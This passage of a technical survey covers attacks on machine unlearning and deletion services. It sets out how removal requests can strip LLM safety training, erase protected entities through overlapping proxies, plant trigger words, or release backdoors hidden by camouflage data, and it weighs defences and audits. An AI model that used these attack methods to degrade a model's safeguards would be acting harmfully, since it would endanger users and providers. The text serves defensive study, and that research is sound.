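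*VeriFi* (2022) applies the idea to federated learning. The client marks its data before leaving and then checks how the model responds to the markers. In one test, the server retrained correctly and the markers' effect faded, but another participant had kept the old model and later used it to restore the deleted information. A client that checks only once would miss this, and *VeriFi* detects such cheating only with some probability. The client also needs continued access to the model after leaving.

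The markers that clients use to check deletion conflict with defences against malicious clients. An honest client's marker is a backdoor, so a server that removes backdoors also removes the client's way of checking that its data was deleted. If the server makes an exception for markers, an attacker can claim that its backdoor is a marker. Cryptographic proofs avoid this conflict, but they don't stop an attacker from requesting the deletion of camouflage data that it really did contribute.

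A server can also misuse information left after a deletion. Replay methods need stored client updates, which can reveal something about the clients' data. An honest operator should delete a departing client's stored updates after unlearning. The other clients' updates may also contain traces of the departing client's data, because they were computed from models that client had influenced.

Other clients may learn about deleted data too. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) studies a system in which clients send statistical summaries and the server computes a simple classifier from them. An attacking client submits one series of chosen summaries before someone else's deletion and another after it, then uses the returned classifiers to work out what changed. Ownership checks block invented summaries but not valid new data. The attack works only if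 no other client changes the system during either series and exactly one deletion happens between them, so batching responses or publishing fewer classifiers makes it harder.

### Clients that join and leave to waste computing time

Slowdown attacks affect more people in federated learning, because retraining also uses the other clients' computers. An attacker could repeatedly join, contribute data and ask for its removal. Nobody appears to have measured such an attack. If removing a client takes as long as it did in *FedCARE*, ten removals handled one at a time would take about 24 hours with retraining and 50 minutes with the fast method.

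The amount of retraining needed to remove a client depends on when it joined. A client that joined in round 1,901 of 2,000 can't have influenced the model saved after round 1,900, so the server can restart from that model and repeat only the last 100 rounds. Removing clients that leave soon after joining therefore takes little retraining. An attacker would do more damage with 20 accounts that all join at the start and leave one at a time after training, since each departure would force almost complete retraining. Restarting from a saved model also keeps the random choices made in earlier rounds, so it has the same weakness to adaptive requesters as sharded training.

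Processing departures in batches limits the computation needed for unlearning here too. A group of hospitals or banks can also agree on notice periods and charge members that leave repeatedly. The GDPR gives the right to erasure to people, not institutions, so a contract can restrict when a hospital withdraws. It can't take away patients' right to have their data erased. In a network of phones, the client is usually the person who holds that right.

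## Handling removal requests to language models

Unlike a federated learning server, which can't see the training data, the provider of a large language model usually has the data but may not be able to find everything a request refers to, because a person or a book can appear in thousands of documents. Requesters ask the provider to remove a person, a work or a topic from the model, and rarely point to training records.

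### From a name to a change in the weights

Before a language model can unlearn a name, someone has to turn the name into a forget set. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) points out that in most research systems the requester supplies the text. The provider can also write questions and answers about the name. Either way, much of the forget set may never have been in the training data. Such non-member requests can ruin an image classifier, but they are a normal part of unlearning in language models.

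Full retraining is rarely an option. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Is Not an Option*, quote an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took 90 days on 25,000 processors. A provider that wants to unlearn something therefore adjusts the existing weights θ, usually by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The forget loss is low when the model no longer produces the text in the forget set. The retain loss is low when the model still does well on other text, and λ sets the balance between them. Four methods appear in the experiments below:

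- Gradient ascent makes the forget text less and less likely, with no natural stopping point.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget text as an answer that people rejected. It pushes less hard as the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also gives the model some preferred text to move towards.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget text and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

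The retain loss can cover only a small sample of what the model knows. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* describes this as an asymmetry, since the facts to forget can be listed but everything else the model knows cannot. The attacks below damage knowledge outside that sample.

### Three ways to answer a request

A provider can handle a removal request by changing the model's weights, filtering its outputs, or leaving the data out of later training. Each option exposes the provider to different attacks.

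Changing the weights exposes the provider to every attack in this section. An output filter leaves the weights alone, so none of these attacks can damage the model. A filter can still block too much, such as answers about everyone who shares the requester's name. It also leaves the information in the model, so it may not satisfy a law that requires erasure.

Leaving data out of the next training run amounts to full retraining with a delay, so it doesn't stop attacks that work against full retraining. For example, an attacker can still activate a backdoor by requesting deletion of the camouflage data that suppresses it.

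It is unclear which of these the large providers do in 2026. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little transparency about how providers handle unlearning requests. In a 2024 complaint, the privacy group noyb said that OpenAI had declined to correct or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth in ChatGPT, and had said it could only block answers to certain prompts, which is a form of filtering. That single case is two years old and doesn't establish what OpenAI or other providers do now. The experiments below all assume that the provider changes the weights, so anyone judging a particular service would need to ask its provider whether it does.

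### Requests that weaken safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful instructions, such as requests for help making weapons. Song and colleagues show that removal requests can undo part of this training. Their attacker can only prompt the model and submit removal requests, and doesn't know which unlearning method the provider uses.

The tests used two small open models, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The harmfulness score is the percentage of 300 harmful instructions for which another model classified the answer as unsafe. In one version of the test, the provider accepted every removal request. In the other, it accepted only requests that automatic filters had recognised as containing personal details, fake news or copyrighted text. The ranges in the last column cover these three kinds of content.

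| Model | Method | Before | After, no filter | After, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | DPO | 7.3% | 61.3% | 53.0–60.7% |
| LLaMA | NPO | 7.3% | 67.0% | 56.7–60.7% |
| LLaMA | Task vector | 7.3% | 32.0% | 35.3–58.0% |
| Phi | DPO | 5.0% | 77.3% | 15.0–59.7% |
| Phi | NPO | 5.0% | 75.7% | 35.7–72.3% |
| Phi | Task vector | 5.0% | 25.0% | 24.3–53.3% |

The table leaves out gradient ascent because models unlearned with it often answered harmful instructions with meaningless repetition, which the judge counted as unsafe. The percentages in the table give a better idea of the damage than the paper's most striking figure, a 193.5-fold increase, which comes from a different set of instructions on which Phi started at only 0.4%.

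The filters hardly helped, since at least 96% of the malicious requests passed. Average scores on five general benchmarks fell by less than 3 points in the tests without filters, so a provider that checks only general ability would miss the attack. The attack also worked with 50 texts instead of about 500, raising harmfulness about fivefold on average. Batching malicious requests with honest ones only slightly weakened the attack, and harmfulness still rose about sixfold with ten honest texts for every malicious one.

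Song and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these malicious requests. It caught 92.7% of them on average, and between 85% and 100% depending on the type of content. At 85%, an attacker who submits 500 texts would get about 75 through, more than the 50 that were enough in the earlier test. They don't report how many honest requests the classifier would reject, which a provider needs to know before using it.

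Testing the updated model before release looks more reliable. A provider can run the same few hundred harmful instructions through the model before and after each batch of removals and discard the update if the share of unsafe answers rises. Even the smallest increase in the table is 10 percentage points, or about 30 more unsafe answers out of 300. As with backdoor scans, the provider should also compare each model with the first released version, because harmfulness tended to rise with every round in a test with requests of only 30 texts each.

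### Removing one entity by deleting others

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, describe the Proxy Unlearning Attack, which uses only requests that the provider has agreed to accept. The attacker wants the model to lose its knowledge of a target, such as a brand, a medical term or a demographic group. To do this without requesting the target's removal, the attacker requests the removal of other entities, called proxies, whose representations inside the model overlap with the target's.

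Each layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B represents a word with 4,096 numbers, but the model stores information about far more than 4,096 people, places and ideas. They can't all have separate directions, so language models normally use overlapping ones, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a model represents a retired footballer by the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated blood disease by (0.95, 0.31). An update that erases everything along the footballer's direction shrinks the disease's vector to 31% of its original length.

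Li and colleagues measure overlap as follows.

1. They insert each name into the same set of questions, run the model, and read its internal numbers at the position of the name in every layer. Averaging over the questions gives a vector h for each entity and layer.
2. They rescale the vectors in each layer, a step called whitening. If C is the covariance matrix of the layer's vectors, the new vector is

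$$\tilde h = C^{-1/2}\, h.$$

3. They compute the cosine similarity of the two rescaled vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two entities count as overlapping if the similarity is at least 0.9 in at least one layer.

Without whitening, a few directions dominate the raw numbers and make the vectors look alike. Suppose a layer has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a similarity of 0.

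### How much damage the proxies did

The attacker could choose proxies from 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public database. The targets were general entities, medical terms and demographic groups. Li and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of an entity by asking what the entity is, what category it belongs to and what people associate with it. They used another language model to grade each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

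When the attacker had access to the weights, the attack lowered the targets' average score by 0.33 to 0.57 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and by 0.15 to 0.36 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The largest drop was for demographic groups on LLaMA, where gradient ascent on the proxies reduced the score from 0.850 to 0.281. Across all settings, targets lost an average of 0.331 and unrelated entities lost 0.082. When the attacker picked the same number of proxies at random, targets lost only 0.052.

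This comparison is good evidence that the choice of proxies matters, but it doesn't prove that shared directions cause all of the damage. Li and colleagues used the same number of random and chosen requests, but they acknowledge that they didn't match how thoroughly the model forgot the proxies. On LLaMA, gradient ascent also damaged the medical and demographic targets more than the proxies, which is odd if the damage to the targets is only spillover from the proxies.

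The overlap also depends strongly on how one measures it. For 30 pairs of demographic groups and proxies, the similarity was almost exactly 1 when the model read the names alone. When the names appeared in questions, it was 0.26, compared with about 0.13 for unrelated pairs.

An attacker without access to the weights can look for overlaps in a related open model. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B. Proxies chosen on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered target scores by 0.15 to 0.29, about as much as in the white-box test. Proxies chosen on the 3-billion-parameter model lowered them by 0.09 to 0.17. The 0.09 drop was for medical terms under NPO, where the chosen proxies did little better than random ones, which caused a drop of 0.085. Li and colleagues didn't test transfer between model families, and a company that keeps its model closed may never have published a related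 one.

More proxies did more damage to the targets. For demographic groups on LLaMA, the drop grew from 0.117 with one proxy per target to 0.417 with sixteen, while on Qwen it had levelled off by eight. The strength of the provider's update mattered even more. One pass of gradient ascent lowered the targets by 0.066 and eight passes lowered them by 0.855, but the proxies fell by similar amounts. Unlearning more gently would therefore protect the targets but leave more of the requested data in the model.

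The least realistic assumption is that the attacker can choose from 100,000 entities. The GDPR lets people request the erasure of their own data, so an attacker who wanted to remove sixteen people whose names overlap with a rival brand would need all of them to cooperate, or a provider that lets anyone nominate topics for removal. Honest requesters could still cause the same damage by accident, and a provider that removes thousands of names a month has to expect some of it.

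### Why checking the requested names misses the harm

After unlearning, a provider normally checks whether the model has forgotten the requested names. In this attack the check passes because the model has forgotten them. The request also gives no hint of the target. For medical terms and demographic groups, the names of targets and proxies shared almost no letter sequences. Their meanings were moderately similar according to a text-comparison model, but without a figure for random pairs for comparison, it is hard to say how unrelated they would look to a reviewer.

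The damaged model often still answers fluently. In examples from Li and colleagues, it described the military as a first-person shooter and Australia as a science fiction film. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar medical term would have no reason to doubt a fluent but wrong answer.

A provider can check for such damage by asking the model about a list of protected names before and after each update. Li and colleagues tried this on LLaMA with NPO, flagging a name if its score fell by at least 0.3 and ended at 0.5 or lower. The check left 25% to 35% of the overlapping targets unflagged with one question per name, and 5% to 18% with all three questions.

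They conclude that questioning the model can't replace measuring overlap. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because overlap only predicts damage, and some of the unflagged names may be undamaged. Asking three questions per protected name takes little computing time compared with the update itself, so a provider has good reason to do it whether or not it also measures overlap.

### Repairing the damage with SAUP

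The defence that Li and colleagues propose, Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP), leaves the unlearning method unchanged and adds a step before and after it. Before unlearning, the provider measures the overlap between the requested names and its protected list, and notes which protected entities are at risk. After unlearning, it trains the model further to minimise

$$a\,L_{\text{prot}} - c\,L_{\text{req}} + b\,L_{\text{other}} + d\,L_{\text{overlap}}.$$

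The positive numbers a, b, c and d set how much each loss counts.

- $L_{\text{prot}}$ is the loss on correct answers about the protected entities at risk, so lowering it restores them.
- $L_{\text{other}}$ is the loss on unrelated entities and keeps general knowledge stable.
- $L_{\text{req}}$ is the loss on the requested entities. The minus sign means that the training keeps pushing them out.
- $L_{\text{overlap}}$ penalises any remaining overlap between a protected entity and a requested one, in and near the layers where the provider found it.

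Because the entities share directions, a step that restores a protected one can also bring back a requested one. Let g_p and g_r be the gradients of the losses on the protected and the requested entities. When they point in similar directions, SAUP removes the shared part:

$$g_p' = g_p - \frac{g_p \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

For example, if g_p = (3, 4) and g_r = (2, 0), the corrected gradient is (0, 4). A small step along it still helps the protected entity but no longer restores the requested one.

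The table shows average scores with gradient ascent as the unlearning method. A good defence restores the target's original score and keeps the requested entities' scores low.

| Model | Targets | Target, original | Target, attacked | Target, repaired | Requested, original | Requested, attacked | Requested, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | General | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.590 |
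| LLaMA | Medical | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.655 |
| LLaMA | Demographic | 0.850 | 0.281 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.382 | 0.460 |
| Qwen | General | 0.840 | 0.695 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.670 | 0.690 |
| Qwen | Medical | 0.925 | 0.683 | 0.848 | 0.828 | 0.718 | 0.703 |
| Qwen | Demographic | 0.899 | 0.623 | 0.839 | 0.817 | 0.635 | 0.671 |

SAUP restored most of the lost knowledge on LLaMA and about half or more on Qwen, but it also brought back some of what people had asked the provider to remove. On LLaMA, the repair reversed between 19% and 54% of the requested forgetting across both unlearning methods. The worst case was general entities under NPO, where the score of the requested entities rose from 0.294 to 0.585. If those entities were people who had asked for erasure, the provider would have failed many of them to protect a brand name. The provider has to check the requested names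 again after the repair, and may have to choose which obligation matters more.

Simpler repairs were worse in this respect. For demographic groups under NPO, retraining on the names that the question check flagged, without separating the overlapping directions, raised scores to 0.705 for the targets and 0.625 for the requested entities, compared with 0.751 and 0.460 for SAUP.

Another limit is that the defence protects only names on the provider's list. The provider also needs correct answers about the requested entities during the repair, so it has to keep some of the information it is deleting until the repair ends. The experiments measured recovery only on targets that the overlap measure had already flagged, so they don't show how much damage the measure would miss. An attacker who knew the threshold of 0.9 could look for proxies slightly below it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

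### Requests that make ordinary words a problem

During unlearning, a model often learns to recognise the text it is meant to forget and to respond to it with made-up facts or a claim of ignorance. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, show that a requester can exploit this by submitting a forget set in which common, harmless words are slightly more frequent than usual. The model then links those words to forgetting and gives poor answers to ordinary users who type them.

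This weakness exists even without an attacker. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that models unlearned with several common methods misbehave when a general-knowledge question contains a word from the forget set. It compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, with the forget-set words as the trigger. If a surgeon called Rose asks for removal, a careless update might also spoil answers to gardening questions that mention roses.

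Standard benchmarks alone could miss this damage, because it depends on particular words in the prompt. A provider could take the most frequent words from each forget set, put them into harmless questions, and compare the model's answers before and after the update. If any word makes the answers clearly worse, the provider should not release the update.

### Wrong answers with convincing reasoning

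Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may use this reasoning to judge whether to trust the answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, chose deletions that make both the reasoning and the answer wrong. In their example, the model classifies a negative film review as positive and, in its reasoning, cites favourable words from the review as evidence.

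The attacker selects records to delete from the data the provider used to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further for a task. (The researchers call this an "exact unlearning attack" because the records are unaltered, although the unlearning is approximate.) An attempt counted as successful only if the answer was wrong and a separate model rated the reasoning as consistent with that answer. On models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, deleting selected records making up 1% to 5% of the data always worked better than deleting random ones. Adding text to the records made the attack stronger, and at 5% its success rate in one test was three times that of random additions.

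These results are limited evidence of how often the attack would succeed in practice. Each test used only 20 targets, and the main task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. For attackers who prepared the deletions on another model, Chen and colleagues report success only relative to the best result (0.85 and 0.94, for example), so the actual rates could be low.

In another test, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the deletions damaged the written reasoning but left the final answers about as good as before, so a provider that grades only the answers would not notice the damage.

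### Narrowing what the model forgets

Several recent methods try to keep forgetting within limits. They intervene at different points, and none of them deals with every attack above.

The provider can stop accepting forget text from requesters. *From Anchors to Supervision* describes a scheme in which the requester gives only a minimal reference to the entity, and the provider works out what the model knows about it and how far the removal should go. This should block the malicious texts described by Song and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, because the attacker no longer writes anything the model trains on. The scheme resembles the lookup that protects image classifiers. It does not stop the Proxy Unlearning Attack, because that attack needs only names.

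A provider that does accept outside text can change the training objective. Ren and colleagues add a term that encourages the model to forget only within the intended scope, and report that this makes the model much more robust to their attack. *Explainable LLM Unlearning through Reasoning* (2026) instead specifies in advance what the model should forget and how it should respond afterwards. This might reduce the nonsense that gradient ascent produces, because the model has a definite answer to learn.

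A provider can also limit how strongly it trains a model to forget. *SAUL* (2026) sets a condition for forgetting and stops training the model to forget once it meets that condition. The paper warns that too strict a condition can still remove related knowledge, and that a model which passes the test may reveal the deleted information under stronger questioning. Stopping early should prevent the worst collapses, but it would probably not protect an overlapping target, which in tests by Li and colleagues deteriorated at almost the same rate as the entities the provider meant to remove.

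### From small open models to deployed services

The models attacked in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, except in one test on GPT-4o. Song and colleagues ran that test through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model on their own data. They used its DPO option to imitate unlearning, and the harmfulness score rose from 7.7% to 17.0%. OpenAI's checks had rejected three known kinds of harmful fine-tuning but accepted this one. When Song and colleagues first screened the data with their own classifier, the score rose only to 8.7%.

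The result shows that the effect isn't confined to tiny models, though it was much weaker than on LLaMA or Phi. The paper suggests that the difference is due to OpenAI's extra safeguards on the model's answers and the limited choice of training settings. The result doesn't show that a stranger's removal request could make ChatGPT less safe, because fine-tuning creates a separate version for the customer who paid for it and doesn't change the model everyone else uses.

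Model size may not be the best guide to risk. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are about equally large, but LLaMA lost roughly twice as much knowledge in the Proxy Unlearning Attack. Unlearning also removed the requested entities less thoroughly from Qwen, so part of the difference comes from how strongly the update worked. Larger models have more capacity to represent entities separately, but they also store information about more entities, and nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

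The results apply most directly to organisations that run small open models themselves and honour removal requests by changing the weights. A company that has fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on customer emails is close to the conditions of these experiments. An attacker can download the original model to look for overlaps, and the company may have no safeguards beyond the model's own training. If the personal data entered only during fine-tuning, a company working at this scale can remove the deleted emails' influence by fine-tuning the original model again without them, rather than using the forgetting methods above.

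## Combining the checks into one procedure and testing it

No single check stops every attack, so a deletion service needs several, ordered so that each can rely on the ones before it. For example, the operator must identify the requester before it can restrict the lookup to that person's records. Checks that need little computing time come before retraining, and the operator publishes nothing until the tests are finished.

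| Step | Attacks it addresses | Evidence | Cost to honest requesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record who contributed what | Non-member requests, planted data | Indirect, since lookup and trial deletion depend on it | The operator stores a link between them and their data |
| 2. Verify the requester | Deleting other people's records | Experiments in which impostors obtained data | Time, and sometimes extra personal details |
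| 3. Look up the stored record | Altered copies and invented records | Huang and colleagues proposed it but tested only a way around it | Sometimes having to pick the record by hand |
| 4. Queue and batch | Slowdown attacks, some adaptive requests | Cost calculations and proofs | Waiting |
| 5. Run the deletion on a copy | Any attack that damages the model | No direct tests | None beyond the wait |
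| 6. Compare behaviour and cost with preset limits | Over-unlearning, released backdoors, slowdown attacks | Good for large drops in accuracy, weak for attacks on one picture | A longer wait if a test fails |
| 7. Release | Adaptive requests, leaks about other people | Proofs, often with weak parameters | Fewer chances to react to a new model |
| 8. Log | Attacks spread over many requests | Cryptographic designs | The log contains personal data |

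An operator can check this list for gaps against *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March of that year. NIST described the 2024 edition as voluntary guidelines. According to the OECD, the catalogue sorts attacks by whether they target availability, integrity or privacy, and gives countermeasures and their limits for each category. Under this scheme, a slowdown attack targets availability and a released backdoor targets integrity.

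### Recording contributions at intake

In *zkUnlearner* (2025), data owners commit to their datasets cryptographically, which fixes the contents. To request a deletion, an owner gives the operator only the positions of the records in that dataset, so the request includes no file that she could alter.

Most operators can get the same benefit from a plain database that stores each record's identifier, account, arrival date and hash. Each entry should also list any duplicates. Li and colleagues cite research in which duplicated training data undermined several security properties of unlearning at once.

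### Quotas per account

*Survey of Security and Data Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) recommends limiting how many deletion requests a user can submit in a given period. It also suggests notifying users of requests made on their accounts and letting them object, which would help when an impostor has passed the identity check.

A quota can't be a reason to refuse a lawful request, so it should limit how many model updates an account can trigger, not how many records the account can delete. The simplest rule is to treat everything an account requests between two cut-off dates as one request.

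Limiting the number of records would do little, because a photo service could hardly set the limit low enough to stop small attacks. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each set with gradient ascent. The worst set raised the error on the retain set to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. One version of a camouflaged attack in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) needed only 5 poison and 15 camouflage records.

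Attackers can also open more accounts. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) describes a detector that helped the Chinese social network Renren ban about 100,000 fake accounts in roughly six months. But the detector looked for signs such as frequent friend requests, which an account that uploads 20 pictures and then waits would not show.

### Batching and delayed publication

Batching limits how often an attacker can force retraining. It also stops requesters from reacting to models between requests, but not from coordinating with each other.

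A guarantee may require assumptions about the deletion requests. The proof in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) assumes that requests don't depend on any released model. It also assumes that other people's requests don't depend on whether a particular group's data was in the training set, or on what that data contained.

Batching alone doesn't satisfy the first assumption, because people can base their requests in the next batch on the last published model. To satisfy it, the operator would have to collect all requests before publishing anything, which is practical only before a model's first release. Honest people then lose the chance to react, as Bob does in the example from Cianfarani and Cohen, even if other people's deletions make the final model reveal their personal information.

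Delaying publication does not make the requests independent of one another, which is the second assumption. If a guild of novelists agrees to withdraw its members' books together, each request depends on the others even if no one has seen a model.

The order of requests also matters if the operator uses approximate unlearning. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) cites evidence that the order and composition of requests affect the resulting model, so an attacker who can time requests has some control over it. The operator could shuffle each batch to reduce this control, though nobody appears to have tested shuffling as a defence.

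Batches can also be too large for some systems. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) proposes running several copies of a model, each of which depends on a secret set of core records. If someone deletes a core record, the operator rebuilds that copy while the others keep working. Attackers don't know which records are in the core, so they can control only how fast requests arrive. If one deletion invalidates a given copy with probability ρ, then B simultaneous deletions invalidate all p copies with probability

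$$\left(1 - (1-\rho)^B\right)^p.$$

For three copies and ρ = 0.5%, the paper states that raising this probability above 1% takes more than 1,300 deletions, but the formula gives 49. With 1,300 deletions the probability is over 99%, so an operator's whole service could stop working if it relied on the printed figure.

Waiting also exposes honest requesters to data breaches, because the operator normally keeps their records until it has finished unlearning them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and Cooper, 2026) proposes RELOAD, which works from auxiliary information instead of the records. It removed entities from a 7-billion-parameter language model in under eight minutes. An operator using RELOAD could erase the original records sooner, but it could then no longer run them through the new model to look for a released backdoor. To run that check, it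 would have to keep the records a little longer, preferably encrypted and away from its other systems.

### Detectors for malicious requests

Liu and colleagues point out that camouflage is hard to recognise because it really is in the training set and usually has no suspicious features. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect it before any retraining, using the model's predictions.

Their first detector measures how uncertain the model is about a record. If P_c is the probability that the model gives to class c, the score is

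$$1 - \sum_c P_c^2.$$

With two classes, a record that the model classifies with 98% confidence gets a score of 0.04, and one with 60% confidence gets 0.48. Camouflage records should score higher than ordinary training data because the poison pushes the model's predictions in the opposite direction.

The other detector, for sharded training, compares the probabilities that the shard models give to the record's correct label. Only one of these models trained on the record, so the others tend to disagree more about camouflage than about ordinary data.

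Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on four image datasets, using a backdoor with a visible trigger. They measured how often each detector scored a random camouflage record higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before any deletions, the uncertainty detector averaged 0.84 without sharding and 0.70 with five shards. The disagreement detector averaged 0.82 with five shards and 0.81 across all shard counts tested. Sharding therefore makes detection harder, but it also forces the attacker to plant more data.

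These results are too low to justify refusing anyone. If the scores of clean and camouflage records follow bell curves of equal width, a result of 0.81 means a threshold that flags 10% of clean records catches only about half of the camouflage. At that threshold, a service with 1,000 honest single-record requests a month would flag about 100 of them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest either rejecting a flagged request or carrying it out and then scanning the model for backdoors. Only the second option is compatible with a legal duty to delete. An operator could probably improve the detectors by averaging the scores of all the records in a request, but the experiments scored each record separately.

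### Testing the updated copy

The operator runs the deletion on a copy while the old model stays in service. It then measures accuracy by class and demographic group, calibration, and the other quantities that earlier attacks damaged. The most useful baseline is a model with the same number of randomly chosen records deleted, because honest deletions can lower accuracy just as much as malicious ones, as they did in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

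Deleting each contributor's data in a trial is a direct way to look for poison, but it can miss poison spread over several accounts. *UTrace* (2024) proves that this kind of tracing can fail even with full retraining.

A separate test checks whether the unlearning method really removes data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes one that needs no access to the model's internals:

1. The auditor prepares groups of records and randomly chooses half of them for the forget set.
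2. The operator's usual software trains a model and unlearns the forget set.
3. The auditor tries to tell from the unlearned model which groups were in the forget set.
4. The auditor repeats this many times and counts the correct guesses.

Random guessing is right half the time. A clearly better score shows that deletions leave traces, and the audit converts that score into a lower bound on ε. If an operator advertises ε = 0.5 and the audit finds that ε is at least 2, the claim is false. A low bound does not prove the claim, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. The audit requires many training runs, so an operator would run it when changing its method, not for every batch.

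### When a test fails

A failed test lets the operator reject an update, but the duty to delete remains. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a regulator that inspects operators and treats a single failed inspection as a violation. The operator then pays a fine and must delete the data properly, even if its model gets worse. This enforcement model is theoretical, but it illustrates why an operator can't plan on keeping an incomplete deletion to preserve accuracy.

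The operator therefore needs a fallback that it can finish before the deadline. If an approximate update fails, the fallback is full retraining. If the fully retrained model also fails, the operator can add new data or retrain without the remaining data from suspicious accounts. If neither works in time, it has to switch off the affected function or withdraw the model. It can't return to the old model permanently, because that model still reflects the deleted data.

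### Limiting what the operator publishes

Exact deletion can expose the data of people who never asked to be deleted. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data whenever the unlearning method meets a standard that full retraining also meets.

Deletions can reveal other people's data. Suppose a service publishes the median of seven salaries, in thousands of euros: 20, 30, 41, 60, 100, 101 and 102. An attacker entered the last three. The median is 60, which is one honest person's salary. After the attacker deletes two of the false entries, the service publishes a new median of 41, which is another honest person's salary. If the service had published only the second median, the attacker would have learned one salary instead of two.

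Publishing fewer versions therefore helps, and so does revealing less about each one. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise language models that had been through unlearning. For a common method called RMU, the classifiers were much more accurate when given the model's internal activations than when given only its text. A provider that offers only text answers therefore reveals less than one that publishes weights.

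Publishing less also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the operator has deleted anything. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that even full retraining does not by itself prove deletion to them. The operator therefore needs separate evidence, such as the cryptographic proofs in *zkUnlearner* or a log that an independent auditor can inspect.

### What to log

For each request, the log should contain the dates, account, record identifiers, batch, software version, test results and final decision, but not the deleted records themselves. The operator can then notice, for instance, that accounts opened in the same week keep asking to delete pictures from the same class.

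Even this log can conflict with a deletion guarantee. The method in *Counterfactual Certification* assumes that between requests the operator keeps only the current model, the remaining data, and public information such as the number and size of requests. A list of which records each person deleted violates this assumption. The operator should at least keep the log separate from the training software, so that the log can't influence later models, and erase entries that are no longer needed.

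### A worked example

All figures in this example are assumptions. A photo service receives 1,000 deletion requests in a 30-day month. Full retraining takes three days and costs €4,000, and testing takes two days. Checking a requester's identity takes up to two days, so a request that arrives just before a cut-off may have to wait for the next cut-off.

The service allows time for a second round of retraining and testing in case the first fails. The longest wait is therefore the interval between cut-offs plus 12 days (2 + 5 + 5). The GDPR normally allows one month, which the service treats as 28 days so that it also meets the deadline in February.

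| Days between cut-offs | Requests per batch | Retraining cost per year | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 233 | €209,000 | 19 days |
| 14 | 467 | €104,000 | 26 days |
| 21 | 700 | €70,000 | 33 days |
| 30 | 1,000 | €49,000 | 42 days |

The service chooses 14 days, the cheapest option in the table that meets the limit. Since the law also requires erasure without undue delay, the service should be able to explain why it didn't choose seven. If an attacker sends 2,000 extra requests, the number of scheduled retrainings stays the same, but staff have more identities to check.

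Sharded training would not save money here. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that handling requests one at a time means retraining on roughly one shard's data per request. With 20 shards, 467 requests would cost as much as 23 full retrainings, or about €93,000 per batch. If the service handled the requests together, they would almost certainly affect every shard, so it would have to retrain all 20 models.

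The service also has to set a pass mark. Suppose it sorts photos into 20 classes, and each class's accuracy varies independently between honest batches, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the service fails a model when any class is more than 2 points below normal, about 37% of honest batches will fail, or roughly ten a year. With a limit of 3 points, fewer than 3% will fail, which is less than one a year.

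The service chooses a threshold of 3 points. The test would then catch an attack that lowers one class by 5 points about 98% of the time, but one that lowers it by 2 points only about 18% of the time. To catch an attacker who does a little damage in each batch, the service compares every model with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous model. Three successive drops of 2 points would then appear as a 6-point drop from the baseline.

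To check for backdoors, the service runs the deleted pictures through the new model. Suppose that after an honest request to delete 200 pictures, the model has a 5% chance of putting each one into the most common wrong class, so about 10 end up there. The service investigates if more than 20 do. If the errors are independent, about one in a thousand honest requests of that size will trigger an investigation.

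If the first model fails, the service still has five days for the second attempt and two days to spare. The second attempt leaves out all remaining pictures from the suspected accounts. If the second model fails too, the service withdraws the affected classes before the deadline and tells the requesters that it has deleted their data.

### Staging attacks on the service

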